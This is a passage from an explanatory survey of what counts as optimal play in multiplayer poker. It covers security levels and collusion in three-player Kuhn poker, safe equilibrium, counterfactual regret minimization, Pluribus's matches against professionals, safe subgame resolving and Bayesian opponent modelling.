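The last column follows from the first. A player can't receive less than their security level in any equilibrium, since they could switch to the strategy that guarantees it. Because the payoffs add to zero, a player also can't receive more than the other two would lose combined at their security levels. These limits apply even to equilibria outside the known family.

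The third player's security level matches the lowest known equilibrium payoff, 1/24. Szafron and colleagues guaranteed this amount only against opponents playing from their family of equilibria, but the third player can apparently secure it even against two colluding opponents. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) proves that in a two-player game, if an equilibrium gives a player exactly their security level, the cautious strategy is also a best response in that equilibrium. The same argument works with three players, so the third player gives up nothing by being cautious when the second player never bluffs.

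The first player is less safe. Two allies who use a single plan, in which one of them never randomises, can take 0.0208 chips per hand from the first player. This is no more than the first player's smallest loss in any known equilibrium. If the allies secretly choose between two such plans before each hand, they can take the full 0.0379.

### Alliances in repeated play

Allies can also profit without leaving equilibrium. Billingham discusses an alliance in the game where only the third player can bet and the pot is five chips. The third player can move money from the first player to the second by raising the total bluffing frequency t from 1/3 towards 2/5.

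Suppose A and B are allies, C plays alone, and the players move round one seat after each hand. Whenever an ally sits third, that ally chooses the t that helps the other:

| First, second, third | Choice of t | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C chooses | 1/12 |
| B, C, A | 1/3 | −1/24 |
| C, A, B | 2/5 | −1/20 |

Over three hands, C loses 1/120 of a chip, or about 0.28 chips per hundred hands.

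C has some ways to retaliate. When C sits first, calling with a king costs C nothing and moves money from the third player to the second. If the third player bluffs only with the jack, C can also call with a queen at no cost, which moves money from the second player to the third. When C sits third, C decides which ally to favour. None of this reduces the allies' total winnings, so it doesn't hurt a pair who share them, but it could break up an alliance in which each member keeps their own winnings.

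van der Werf (2022), in *Analysis of Nash equilibria for Kuhn poker and its extensions*, also shows that following a single-hand equilibrium can lose money on average when three players play Kuhn poker repeatedly. In that game, allies who stay within the known equilibria can win 1/288 of a chip per hand from the third person. The security levels imply that the best coordinated plan wins 0.0076 per hand, averaged over the seats. Friendly choices among equilibria therefore achieve almost half of what full collusion could.

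### Is the worst case worth preparing for?

The main objection to this view is that in poker the best guarantee can be a heavy loss. Farina and colleagues also solved three-player versions of Leduc poker, a test game in which a shared card appears after the first of two betting rounds. The ante is one chip, and raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second. Averaged over the three seats, a lone player's guarantee is:

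| Game | Guaranteed result per 100 hands, in chips |
|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 4 cards | −0.8 |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | −3.0 |
| Leduc poker, 4 ranks, one raise per round | −12.3 |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks, one raise per round | −30.5 |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, two raises per round | −88.1 |

A player who never puts in more than the ante loses at most 100 chips per hundred hands. In the last game, the best strategy guarantees a result only slightly better than that, so a player who cares only about the worst case has little reason to prefer skilful play to folding. The guarantee for Texas hold'em is unknown, and the game is far too large for this algorithm, which did not solve a version of liar's dice with four-sided dice in six hours when the lone player sat second or third.

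These figures assume that the two opponents care only about their combined winnings. Together they win whatever the lone player loses, but one of them may have to lose money so that the other can win more, as the cautious opponent does in Guts. Opponents who each play for themselves have no reason to accept that loss. A player who prepares for collusion gives up profit against ordinary opponents to limit losses against colluding ones.

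Defenders of the worst-case view can reply that such conspiracies are a real danger. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) uses poker collusion as an example of a team game in which partners try to avoid detection and share their earnings afterwards. The rules forbid collusion because an honest player cannot fully defend against it. Opponents can also do the most damage without conspiring or sacrificing anything, as when two players in the majority game happen to share a habit.

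Still, the ban on collusion weakens the case for worst-case play. Players can reasonably plan for opponents who act separately when organisers enforce the ban. Without enforcement, a player who wants the best guarantee should sit out, which guarantees a payoff of zero.

### Safe equilibrium

Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, proposes a compromise between equilibrium play, which can place too much trust in opponents, and worst-case play, which can be "exceedingly conservative". The player assumes that, with some probability ε, each opponent tries to minimise the player's payoff, and otherwise plays a best response to everyone else. In a *safe equilibrium*, the player's strategy is a best response to this mixture.

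Ganzfried's example is Chicken. If both drivers swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each swerves 90% of the time. Always swerving gives the best guarantee, a loss of at most 1.

A hostile driver always goes straight. As long as ε is at most 0.1, the opponent can still go straight 10% of the time overall, as in the equilibrium, so swerving 90% of the time remains part of a safe equilibrium. Above 0.1, the opponent goes straight too often, and the player should always swerve. In another of Ganzfried's examples, where a defender guards one of three targets, intermediate values of ε produce a strategy that is neither the equilibrium strategy nor the one with the best guarantee.

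A safe equilibrium always exists, but finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact algorithm took almost eight minutes on average for three players with only five actions each. The player also has to choose ε, which requires a judgement about opponents that worst-case reasoning avoids.

Safe equilibrium has a more serious weakness with three or more players, because Ganzfried's definition leaves out coordinated attacks. Each hostile opponent chooses the most harmful strategy while the others' strategies stay fixed. In the majority game, everyone choosing 0 is a safe equilibrium for every value of ε, even when both opponents are certain to be hostile. If only one of them switched to 1, the player would gain 1/2, so neither has a reason to switch alone. If both switched, the player would lose 1, while choosing by a fair coin would limit the average loss to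 1/2.

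## The view that optimal play is what self-play learns and results confirm

Equilibrium play depends on the other players choosing the same equilibrium, and worst-case play gives up profit to guard against attacks that may never happen. In two related views, a player is judged by results instead. Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, call a player rational if, in hindsight, no alternative would have earned more. Brown and Sandholm judge a program by whether it consistently beats human players, including elite professionals, rather than by whether it satisfies a solution concept. Both views lead to the same algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization, which drives regret towards zero in self-play and produced the core of Pluribus's strategy.

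### Rationality in hindsight

A player's *regret* is how much more they would have earned over past play with the best fixed alternative. Averaged over T rounds, it is

Rᵢ = max over σ′ of (1/T) Σₜ [uᵢ(σ′, σ₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(σᵗ)].

Here σᵗ is the strategy profile in round t, σ₋ᵢᵗ is the other players' part of it, and σ′ is a single strategy that player i could have used in every round. A learning method is *no-regret* if it brings this number to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other players do. Morrill and colleagues call a player who learns this way *hindsight rational*.

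A player with no regret eventually averages at least their security level, because one of the fixed strategies they are compared with guarantees that much against any opponents. They often earn more. In the majority game, where the odd one out loses 1, a learner whose opponents have both settled on the number 1 soon chooses 1 as well and stops losing, while a player who keeps tossing a coin loses 1/2 on average. If the opponents instead secretly use a shared coin toss to pick the same number each round, every fixed strategy averages −1/2, so a learner who loses 1/2 on average has no regret.

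The calculation leaves out how opponents would have reacted to a different strategy. In the Lemonade Stand Game, standing still worked because it gave other sellers a reason to move to the opposite spot. A seller who compares strategies while holding the others' past positions fixed misses that benefit.

### Regret matching

The simplest way to remove regret is to choose each action in proportion to how much the player regrets not having chosen it. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round. A player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have been a dollar better, for a draw, and scissors two dollars better, for a win. So in the next round the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

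Suppose the player then chooses scissors and loses to rock. Rock would have earned one dollar more, and paper two dollars more. Adding these to the earlier regrets gives 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the player next chooses them with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. An action with a negative total gets probability zero. If no total is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

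This method would need a separate total for every complete plan, and even three-player Kuhn poker has 65,536 plans for each player. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, solved the problem in 2007 by keeping separate totals at each information set. Their algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), works as follows:

1. All players start by choosing every action with equal probability.
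2. At each information set, the algorithm calculates what each action would earn if everyone followed their current strategies afterwards, and subtracts what the player's current strategy earns there.
3. It multiplies the difference by the probability that the deal and the other players' actions would lead to that information set if the player tried to reach it. This is why the regret is "counterfactual". The result goes into a running total for the action.
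4. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.
5. After many rounds, the algorithm returns each player's average strategy.

Nobody has to play any hands, because the algorithm knows every player's strategy and can calculate the results of actions that nobody took. *Regret and Poker* (Sturtevant, 2013) explains this with an extract from Michael Johanson's thesis.

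In two-player Kuhn poker, the first player's opening decision with the jack develops like this when both players update together:

| Round | Probability of betting | Betting earns | Checking earns | Total regret for not betting | Total regret for not checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −5/4 | 3/8 | −3/8 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 3/8 | | | | |

In round 1, the opponent folds half the time, even with the king, so bluffing looks cheap. The current strategy earns the average of −1/2 and −5/4, which is −7/8. Betting is 3/8 better and checking 3/8 worse, so in round 2 the first player bets every jack. Meanwhile, the opponent's own regrets have taught them to call with every queen and king, and the bluff now loses two chips. Checking would lose only one. That adds 1 to the total for checking and nothing to the total for betting. In round 3, the first player bluffs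 with 3/8 of jacks. (The table leaves out the weight from step 3. It is always 1/3 here, the probability of getting the jack, so it does not change the proportions.)

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. It follows that

Rᵢ ≤ Δ · |I| · √A / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the best and worst possible results, |I| is the number of the player's information sets and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. In three-player Kuhn poker, the limit is 6 × 16 × √2 / √T, or about 136/√T chips. Four times as many rounds halve it.

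The algorithm usually does much better than this limit. Zinkevich and colleagues ran it for two billion rounds on a simplified version of two-player limit hold'em with 1.65 trillion game states. Within that version, a best response could win only 0.0022 small bets per hand from the resulting strategy, compared with 0.75 from a player who folds every hand.

### What no regret implies for two players and for three

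With two players, the average strategies approach an equilibrium. Let xₜ and yₜ be the two players' strategies in round t, x̄ and ȳ their averages, and ū the first player's average payoff over all rounds. If neither player's regret exceeds ε, then for any alternatives x′ and y′,

u(x′, ȳ) ≤ ū + ε and u(x̄, y′) ≥ ū − ε.

Setting y′ = ȳ in the second inequality gives u(x̄, ȳ) ≥ ū − ε. The first player can therefore gain at most 2ε by switching from x̄, and the same argument limits the second player's gain.

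This proof works because a strategy's average payoff against y₁, y₂ and so on equals its payoff against their average, ȳ. With two opponents, this may not hold, because their strategies can change together. In the majority game, two opponents who always switch between 0 and 1 together can each average out to a fair coin. Any fixed choice then loses 1/2 on average to them, but would break even against two independent fair coins.

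The players do approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint distribution over play from which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent. Brown and Sandholm write that, with any number of players, CFR still guarantees that each player eventually does as well during self-play as the best fixed strategy would have done. They add that CFR abandons every action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, and then every action that becomes worse in this sense once those actions are gone.

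### When the correlation disappears

A coarse correlated equilibrium can be quite different from any Nash equilibrium. Suppose A and B play the majority game using the same coin toss, while C tosses a separate coin. A and B always agree, so they win 1/2 each whenever C picks the other number. On average, A and B win 1/4 each and C loses 1/2. C cannot gain by committing to a number, and if A or B committed to one, that player's average would drop to zero. This is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but C gets only the security level, whereas every Nash equilibrium pays everyone zero.

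Players who learn together do not need a real coin, because the history of earlier rounds can coordinate them, as MacQueen and Wright (2023) point out in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. That history is lost when a player takes their average strategy to a new table. A's average strategy is to toss a coin, which earns nothing against two opponents who toss their own.

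Ann and Bob lose even more. If one coin decides whether both go to the opera or both go to the match, each averages 1.5, as Neller and Lanctot calculate. If each tosses their own coin, they meet only half the time and average 0.75. They are also no longer in equilibrium, because Ann could average 1 by always going to the opera. MacQueen and Wright use the same game with 1 subtracted from every payoff, so using separate coins turns an average gain of 0.5 each into an average loss of 0.25. The players in all these examples take their strategies from the same equilibrium, so agreeing on an equilibrium is not enough if it needs a shared signal.

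Morrill and colleagues conclude that a player should keep learning during play instead of switching to an average strategy. The no-regret guarantee then applies to the opponents the player actually meets. But learning can take a long time. For three-player Kuhn poker, the general bound of 136/√T falls below a hundredth of a chip only after about 184 million rounds. A player at a real table also has less information than CFR, which knows the opponents' strategies and can therefore calculate what every other action would have earned.

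### Which alternatives count

"No regret" also depends on which alternatives the player considers. Morrill and colleagues show this with a version of Ann and Bob's game in which Ann can first upgrade both seats for free, which is worth 1 more to each of them if they meet. Suppose a coin decides where they go and Ann never upgrades. She averages 1.5, but she could average 2.5 by upgrading and still following the coin. She nevertheless has no regret in the usual sense, which compares her play only with fixed strategies that ignore the coin. The best of these is to always upgrade and go to the opera, which would get her 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, also an average of 1.5.

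CFR would not leave Ann in this position. Morrill and colleagues prove that CFR also removes regret towards plans that change the decisions leading to one point and then go back to following the signal. They construct a version of rock-paper-scissors in which CFR keeps missing a possible gain. Both players lose if they tie, and one of them can earn a bonus by predicting whether the other has chosen rock. The players learn to avoid ties, so if that player has just chosen rock, they should predict that the opponent has not. CFR evaluates the prediction as if the player's own choice carried no information about the opponent's. Broader tests exist, but they prove that no test a computer can apply efficiently includes all the others.

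### How Pluribus worked

Brown and Sandholm studied six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. They knew that their methods had no strong guarantee with more than two players, but argued that results could provide evidence where theory could not.

Before playing anyone, Pluribus used CFR to compute a strategy for the whole game, called the *blueprint*, by playing copies of itself without any human data. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. Brown and Sandholm made it manageable by allowing only one to 14 bet sizes at each decision and by treating similar hands as identical, such as a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight. The program also updated its regrets from simulated hands rather than every possible hand. Early in the computation, it gave later iterations more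 weight so that the influence of its random start would fade quickly.

Pluribus played from the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds. After that, it searched a limited distance ahead for a better strategy in its current situation. A chess program handles a limited search by estimating the value of each position where the search ends. In poker, the value of a position also depends on the strategy a player used to reach it.

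Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the difficulty. If one player chooses first, in secret, and assumes that the opponent will then pick each option a third of the time, every choice appears to be worth zero, so always choosing rock looks as good as any other strategy. But an opponent who notices this will always choose paper and win.

Pluribus therefore modeled each player as able to choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand at the point where its search stopped looking ahead. One was the blueprint, and the other three were versions of it biased toward folding, calling and raising, respectively. An unbalanced strategy scored badly in the search because opponents could switch to the version that punished it. Before acting, Pluribus also computed a strategy for every hand it could hold, so that its bets would not reveal its cards. Each search took between one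 and 33 seconds.

Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents during a match. The two views in this section differ on this point, because a hindsight-rational player would keep learning during play. Pluribus's regret was low in self-play, but that implies nothing about how high its regret might be against humans.

### The matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two kinds of match and measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/game). The big blind is a bet that one player has to make before the betting starts.

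| Players | Hands | Pluribus's average | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals and one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 mbb/game | 25 | 0.028 |
| One professional and five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 mbb/game | 15 | 0.014 |

The professionals had each won more than $1 million at poker. Thirteen of them played in the first match, five at a time, over 12 days. They used fixed aliases, so they could study Pluribus's habits, and shared $50,000 according to their results. In the second match, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Elias lost 40 mbb/game (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20), so Ferguson's loss on its own could easily have been bad luck.

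Pluribus's average of 48 mbb/game is 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, which Brown and Sandholm consider a very high win rate among professionals. The estimate is imprecise. Two standard errors either side give a range from −2 to 98 mbb/game, even after a statistical method removed much of the luck from Pluribus's results. Because the humans' strategies were unknown, the method could not be applied to their results, so the match could not establish how they ranked or who had lost the money. *SpinGPT* (2025) notes that one top professional finished roughly even.

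The match against five copies of Pluribus is close to a test of equilibrium. Six copies would each average zero as the seats rotate. If their strategies form an equilibrium, nobody who replaces one of them can average more than zero, and neither professional did. But the professionals tried only two of the possible strategies, and a best response might have won a great deal. The copies could not deliberately collude, because Pluribus did not know who else was at the table. But they shared habits learned in training, and, as in the majority game, shared habits alone can make an outsider lose.

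The match with one copy of Pluribus is better evidence that it could do well against unfamiliar opponents. If self-play had approached an equilibrium, the five opponents had no reason to follow it. Players who choose their strategies separately can in principle do badly, but Pluribus still won. MacQueen and Wright suggest that poker may be unusually favourable to self-play because, as such programs play it, it resembles a set of two-player games.

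Neither match shows that Pluribus played optimally in any strict sense. It beat these opponents, but another strategy might have won more from them. Ten thousand hands may also be too few for humans to find a weakness and exploit it. Brown and Sandholm mention that programs had beaten top humans at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but humans learned to beat the programs as they gained experience.

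Brown and Sandholm also treat Pluribus as an independent source of advice on optimal play. During self-play, it gradually stopped "limping", or entering the betting by just calling the big blind, except from the seat that has already put in half that amount. Professionals already agreed with this. But Pluribus often made "donk bets", in which a player who ended one betting round by calling starts the next by betting, which conventional wisdom considers a mistake. The agreement about limping is stronger evidence about optimal play than the disagreement about donk bets, because a single training run cannot show whether Pluribus would learn the same habits if trained again.

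### Multiplayer programs since 2019

Later papers still treat Pluribus as the reference point for poker with more than two players. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) calls it superhuman and notes that nobody has solved a multiplayer version of hold'em the way researchers solved two-player limit hold'em in 2015.

Poker programs have fewer public tests than before. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), the annual competition between programs ended in 2018, and matches against top professionals are hard to arrange because the players can earn so much elsewhere. Since 2021, researchers have been able to test programs online against Slumbot, the competition's last winner.

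Many recent experiments use language models. *SpinGPT* reported in 2025 that even the leading models could not play competently when researchers simply asked them to, partly because their training data contained few good records of poker hands. Li and Huang report that by 2026 researchers had built language-model agents that played without a trained solver.

*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tests language models in six-player no-limit hold'em and in two-player matches against Slumbot. The two-player results show that a short match establishes little. Over 100 hands each, GPT-5-mini won about 2.4 big blinds per hand, while the larger GPT-5 lost 0.7. Pluribus won 0.048 per hand against professionals, and showing this took 10,000 hands and a method for reducing the effect of luck. Matches have to be very long if their results are to decide what counts as optimal.

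### Refining a strategy in the middle of a hand

The search that Pluribus ran during a hand can make its whole strategy easier to exploit, because changing one part of a strategy may give opponents a reason to play differently earlier in the hand. Researchers call the part of the game that begins at the current point a *subgame*, and working out a new strategy for it *resolving*.

With two players, a program can make resolving safe by solving a modified subgame, called a *gadget game*. The opponent first chooses whether to stop and take what they would have earned against the blueprint, or play on against the new strategy. If they never do better by playing on, the new strategy is no easier to exploit than the blueprint.

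Li and Huang show why this does not work with three players. In their example, player i changes strategy, player j can stay or move, and player k has no decisions. The payoffs of i, j and k are:

| | j stays | j moves |
|---|---|---|
| i keeps the blueprint | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| i uses the new strategy | 0, −1, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

Under the blueprint, j stays and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The new strategy leaves i's payoff unchanged but moves 1 from j to k. Now j can gain 1 by moving, so the best-response gap rises from 0 to 1. Checking what j can earn does not reveal the problem, because j's best reply still earns 0, the same as under the blueprint. Only k earns more than under the blueprint. The second player in three-player Kuhn poker can also move money between opponents, but there the opponents' strategies remain best responses. In Li and Huang's example, j has a reason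 to move, and i then loses 1.

Li and Huang prove a limit on how far resolving can raise the gap:

new gap ≤ old gap + A + M + Θ + ε.

A is how much the player could already gain by changing only their play in the subgame, if the others kept to the blueprint. M is the total amount by which the opponents could exceed their blueprint payoffs. Θ is how much the sum of all payoffs can change, which is zero in poker without a house fee. ε is how far the new strategy falls short of a best response to the blueprint. In the example, k's gain makes M equal to 1 and the other terms are zero, so the limit is exact.

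The term A matters because the more a player takes from an opponent in the subgame, the more reason that opponent has to avoid it. In another example, an opponent could already gain 1 by ending the game early. Once the player takes 1 from that opponent in the subgame, ending early would gain the opponent 2.

A program can calculate such a limit after each refinement and keep the blueprint if the limit is too high. Li and Huang tested this "certificate" on three-player Kuhn poker and three-player Leduc poker, with blueprints of varying quality. They called a refinement harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes, and used the same tolerance for accepting one:

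| Refinement method | Kuhn: harmful | Kuhn: accepted | Leduc: harmful | Leduc: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% | 12% | 80% |
| Standard gadget game | 29% | 41% | 2% | 86% |
| Gadget game with weights like those of Pluribus | 20% | 43% | 2% | 87% |

The certificate rejected every harmful refinement, but it also rejected harmless ones. With the standard gadget game in Kuhn poker, 29% of refinements were harmful and the certificate accepted 41%, so the other 30% were harmless refinements that it rejected. The highest rates of harm, 80% and 12%, come from the crudest method, in which the player exploits the blueprint's version of the opponents. More careful methods do less harm but are still not safe.

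The tolerance is large for a game as small as Kuhn poker, where the second player loses an average of 1/48, or about 0.021 antes, in the known equilibria. The worst refinement the certificate accepted there raised the gap by 0.018, whereas the choice of equilibrium changes the first player's payoff by at most 0.010.

Checking a refinement is much faster than computing one. In six-player Kuhn poker, solving the gadget game took about 170 minutes, while computing the certificate took 27 seconds. Li and Huang suggest adding the certificate to programs like Pluribus, but their theorem covers only searches that continue to the end of the hand. Pluribus stopped earlier and assumed that its opponents would then choose among four strategies. An opponent's best reply might not be among the four, and the certificate would then underestimate what that opponent could gain. Li and Huang describe extending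 the certificate to such searches as the main open problem.

### Which equilibrium to aim for when refining

Even a safe refinement may not be a good one. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that a gadget game can have infinitely many equilibria that all have the same value there but perform very differently in the full game. The results are for two-player zero-sum games, where the choice of equilibrium normally doesn't matter.

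In their example, the second player secretly chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 for a correct guess, gets 0 for a wrong one, and can also forfeit and lose 1. The best strategy is to guess heads or tails with equal probability, which earns 1/2 on average. Suppose the blueprint forfeits half the time and guesses heads otherwise. It then earns an average of 0 against heads and −1/2 against tails.

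In the standard gadget game, any strategy that earns at least as much as the blueprint against each choice gives the second player no reason to play on, so it is part of an equilibrium. This includes the best strategy, but also the blueprint, which still forfeits half the time. The *max-margin* gadget game instead selects the strategy whose smallest improvement over the blueprint is as large as possible. Its only solution is to guess heads three-quarters of the time, which improves the result by 3/4 against either choice. This method cannot find the best strategy, because its solution earns only 1/4 against tails.

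Kubíček and colleagues propose keeping the standard gadget game but assuming a tiny probability that the opponent plays on by mistake. The player must then respond well even in situations that a perfect opponent would avoid, as in Selten's trembling-hand test. The mistakes are most likely in the situations that the blueprint would reach most often. In tests on Leduc poker, liar's dice and the card game Goofspiel, the resulting strategy could be less than half as exploitable as one from an ordinary equilibrium of the gadget game.

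Kubíček and colleagues recommend their concept as the standard for refining strategies. Li and Huang cite that paper but describe the right target as an open question. The choice is harder with three players because two equilibria of the same subgame can also give the players different payoffs. A program that refines its strategy during play may therefore have to choose between equilibria several times in a single hand.

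## The view that optimal play is the best response to the opponents at the table

With three or more players, no single strategy is best against all opponents, so calling a strategy optimal requires saying which opponents it is best against. On the view in this section, a player should watch how the opponents at the table play, estimate their strategies and choose the best response to that estimate.

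A player who best-responds to the opponents at the table doesn't need them to agree on an equilibrium or even know what one is. In the majority game, where the odd one out loses, a player who has seen both opponents choose 1 ten times in a row has a good reason to choose 1 that equilibrium theory alone does not provide. Computing a best response is also easier than finding an equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete for a three-player game. The difficult part is estimating the opponents' strategies. Once those are fixed, only one player has anything left to decide, and *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that computing a best response then takes time proportional to the size of the game, however many opponents there are.

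### Building a model when cards are hidden

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can model an opponent whose strategy never changes just by counting the opponent's moves. Ganzfried (2025) describes the usual method in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*. The player starts with the same imaginary count for each move, adds one to a move's count whenever the opponent uses it, and assumes that the opponent chooses moves in proportion to their counts. Over many rounds, these proportions approach the opponent's true strategy.

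Counting doesn't work in poker, because a player who folds does not show their card. When an opponent folds to a bet, the bettor doesn't know whether to count a folded jack or a folded queen. Online, everyone normally sees the cards of all players who reach a showdown, but in live games a losing player can often discard their hand without showing it.

Bayesian modelling deals with hidden cards by assigning probabilities to complete strategies instead of counting actions. The player starts with a *prior*, a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using. After each hand, the player multiplies each probability by the chance that the strategy would have produced what the player saw, allowing for every card the opponent could have held, and rescales the results to add to 1. The player then responds to the average of the strategies, weighted by these new probabilities.

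Suppose that the second player in three-player Kuhn poker doesn't know which card the third player bluffs with. The third player might bluff with half of all jacks and no queens, or with half of all queens and no jacks, and the second player considers these equally likely. The second player is dealt the queen, the first two players check, the third bets and the first folds. The first player follows the equilibrium strategy, which calls this bet only with the ace. The other two players can hold six equally likely pairs of cards, and the table gives the probability of a bet and a fold for each:

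| First player's card | Third player's card | If the third bluffs with jacks | If the third bluffs with queens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | King | 0 | 0 |
| Jack | Ace | 1 | 1 |
| King | Jack | 1/2 | 0 |
| King | Ace | 1 | 1 |
| Ace | Jack | 0 | 0 |
| Ace | King | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 5/12 | 4/12 |

A player who bluffs with jacks is slightly more likely to bet, so the probability that the bettor is such a player rises from 1/2 to 5/(5 + 4) = 5/9. If the second player folds, they learn nothing more. If they call and see a jack, the probability rises to 1. If they call and see an ace, it returns to 1/2, because both kinds of player bet every ace.

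The second player must also decide whether to call. At the start of the hand, the average third player bluffs with a quarter of jacks and a quarter of queens. When such a player bets and the second player holds the queen, the chance of a jack is (1/4)/(2 + 1/4) = 1/9. Compared with folding, calling gains four chips against a jack and loses one against an ace, for an average loss of 4/9 of a chip. Calling would only break even if the third player were certain to bluff with half of all jacks, so the second player should fold if they have any doubt about which of the two strategies the third player is using.

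Responding to an average is correct because any strategy has the same expected payoff against an uncertain opponent as against the average of that opponent's possible strategies. One of Ganzfried's two conditions is that the average must be over complete plans, because averaging the probabilities at each decision separately can mislead when a player acts more than once in a hand. Suppose an opponent in two-player Kuhn poker is equally likely to be someone who always opens with a bet when holding the king or someone who always checks the king and then calls. If the model arbitrarily specifies that the first type would fold the king after checking, the average probability of a call after a check is 1/2, even though any opponent who actually checks a king always calls.

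With several opponents, the average must also preserve any connection between their strategies. Suppose two opponents in the majority game have either both settled on 0 or both settled on 1, with equal probability. A player who averages each opponent separately treats their choices as independent coin tosses and expects to break even, but loses 1/2 on average with either choice. The player would therefore wrongly refuse to pay 1/4 to sit out.

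### A modelling program at a three-player table

In *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2022), Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick tested a Bayesian program on three-player Kuhn poker. The program kept six models, one for each of its two opponents in each of the three seats. Before a match, it drew ten random strategies for each model from a prior centred on an equilibrium in the middle of the known family, with b = 1/8, where b is the second player's bluffing frequency. For the first 100 hands, it played an equilibrium strategy with b = 0 while updating the probability of each sampled strategy. It then played a best response to its current models.

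Its opponents were ten student programs and three programs based on equilibria from the known family. The matches had the same format as in the 2018 tournament. Ganzfried and colleagues then repeated the tournament with a prior centred on choosing every action with equal probability. The results are in thousandths of a chip per hand:

| Program | Equilibrium-based prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
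| Bayesian program | 48 | −54 |
| Equilibrium, b = 0 | 37 | 47 |
| Equilibrium, b = 1/8 | 35 | 44 |
| Equilibrium, b = 1/4 | 30 | 40 |
| Best student program | 34 | 46 |
| Worst student program | −172 | −175 |

The Bayesian program won about 1.1 chips per hundred hands more than the best equilibrium program in the main tournament. The standard errors are at most 0.6, so luck does not explain the lead. As in 2018, much of the money came from very weak play, and the worst student program accounted for 63% of all losses. The experiment therefore shows that modelling can beat equilibrium play at a table with exploitable opponents, but it is weaker evidence about tables where everyone is competent.

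With a uniform prior, the winning program became the second-worst. Ten random samples around uniform play are unlikely to include one resembling a sensible opponent, and a best response to a badly wrong model can lose heavily. The successful version therefore relied on equilibrium theory both for its first 100 hands and for its prior about the opponents. A defender of equilibrium play could fairly describe it as an equilibrium program that makes corrections.

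Its models were also rough. The program tracked the probability of each combination of samples, but then averaged each opponent and each decision separately, so neither condition for a correct average held. Using more samples improved the results but quickly requires much more computation. Ten samples for each of two opponents give 100 combinations, and ten for each of the five opponents at a six-player table give 100,000.

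### Why sampled models may never become accurate

A good model of an opponent should approach the opponent's true strategy if that strategy never changes and the match goes on long enough. Ganzfried calls this property *consistency* and showed in 2025 that the sampling method lacks it, even with two players.

One reason is that an average cannot be more extreme than the strategies that go into it. Suppose an opponent plays rock 80% of the time, but none of the strategies the program sampled plays it more than 50%. However many rounds the program watches, its model will never put rock above 50%.

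The method can fail even when some average of the samples is exactly right. Suppose the opponent chooses each option a third of the time and the samples are these:

| Sample | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

Giving each sample equal weight would reproduce the opponent's strategy, but Bayesian updating treats the samples as rival explanations of the whole match. If the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors 100 times each, sample A is (0.032/0.030)¹⁰⁰, or about 635, times as probable as C. The program then assigns almost all probability to A and always plays scissors, with a predicted gain of 0.2 per round. It actually breaks even, and it will start to lose if the opponent notices.

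Ganzfried's remedy, FMAP, searches all possible strategies, rather than a sample of them, for the one most probable given the prior and everything the player has seen. Ganzfried represents strategies in the sequence form, which lists a player's sequences of actions with each card. This makes every local maximum a global maximum, so a computer can find the most probable strategy through repeated small improvements. The resulting model is consistent, provided that the player keeps collecting enough information about every relevant part of the opponent's strategy.

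The test was two-player Kuhn poker against 100 randomly generated opponents, with the program always acting first. After 3,000 hands, FMAP was earning 0.573 chips per hand, against 0.537 to 0.557 for three sampling methods. A player who knew each opponent's strategy would have earned 0.576. The best equilibrium strategy for each opponent, chosen with full knowledge of how that opponent played, earned only 0.173.

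Modelling looked unusually profitable against these opponents because randomly generated players often make blunders such as folding the king. The program also started from a uniform prior, which failed badly in the three-player tournament but worked here because Ganzfried drew the opponents from that same prior. Real opponents do not come from a known distribution, so the quality of the prior matters more against them.

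### Estimating strategies from partial observations

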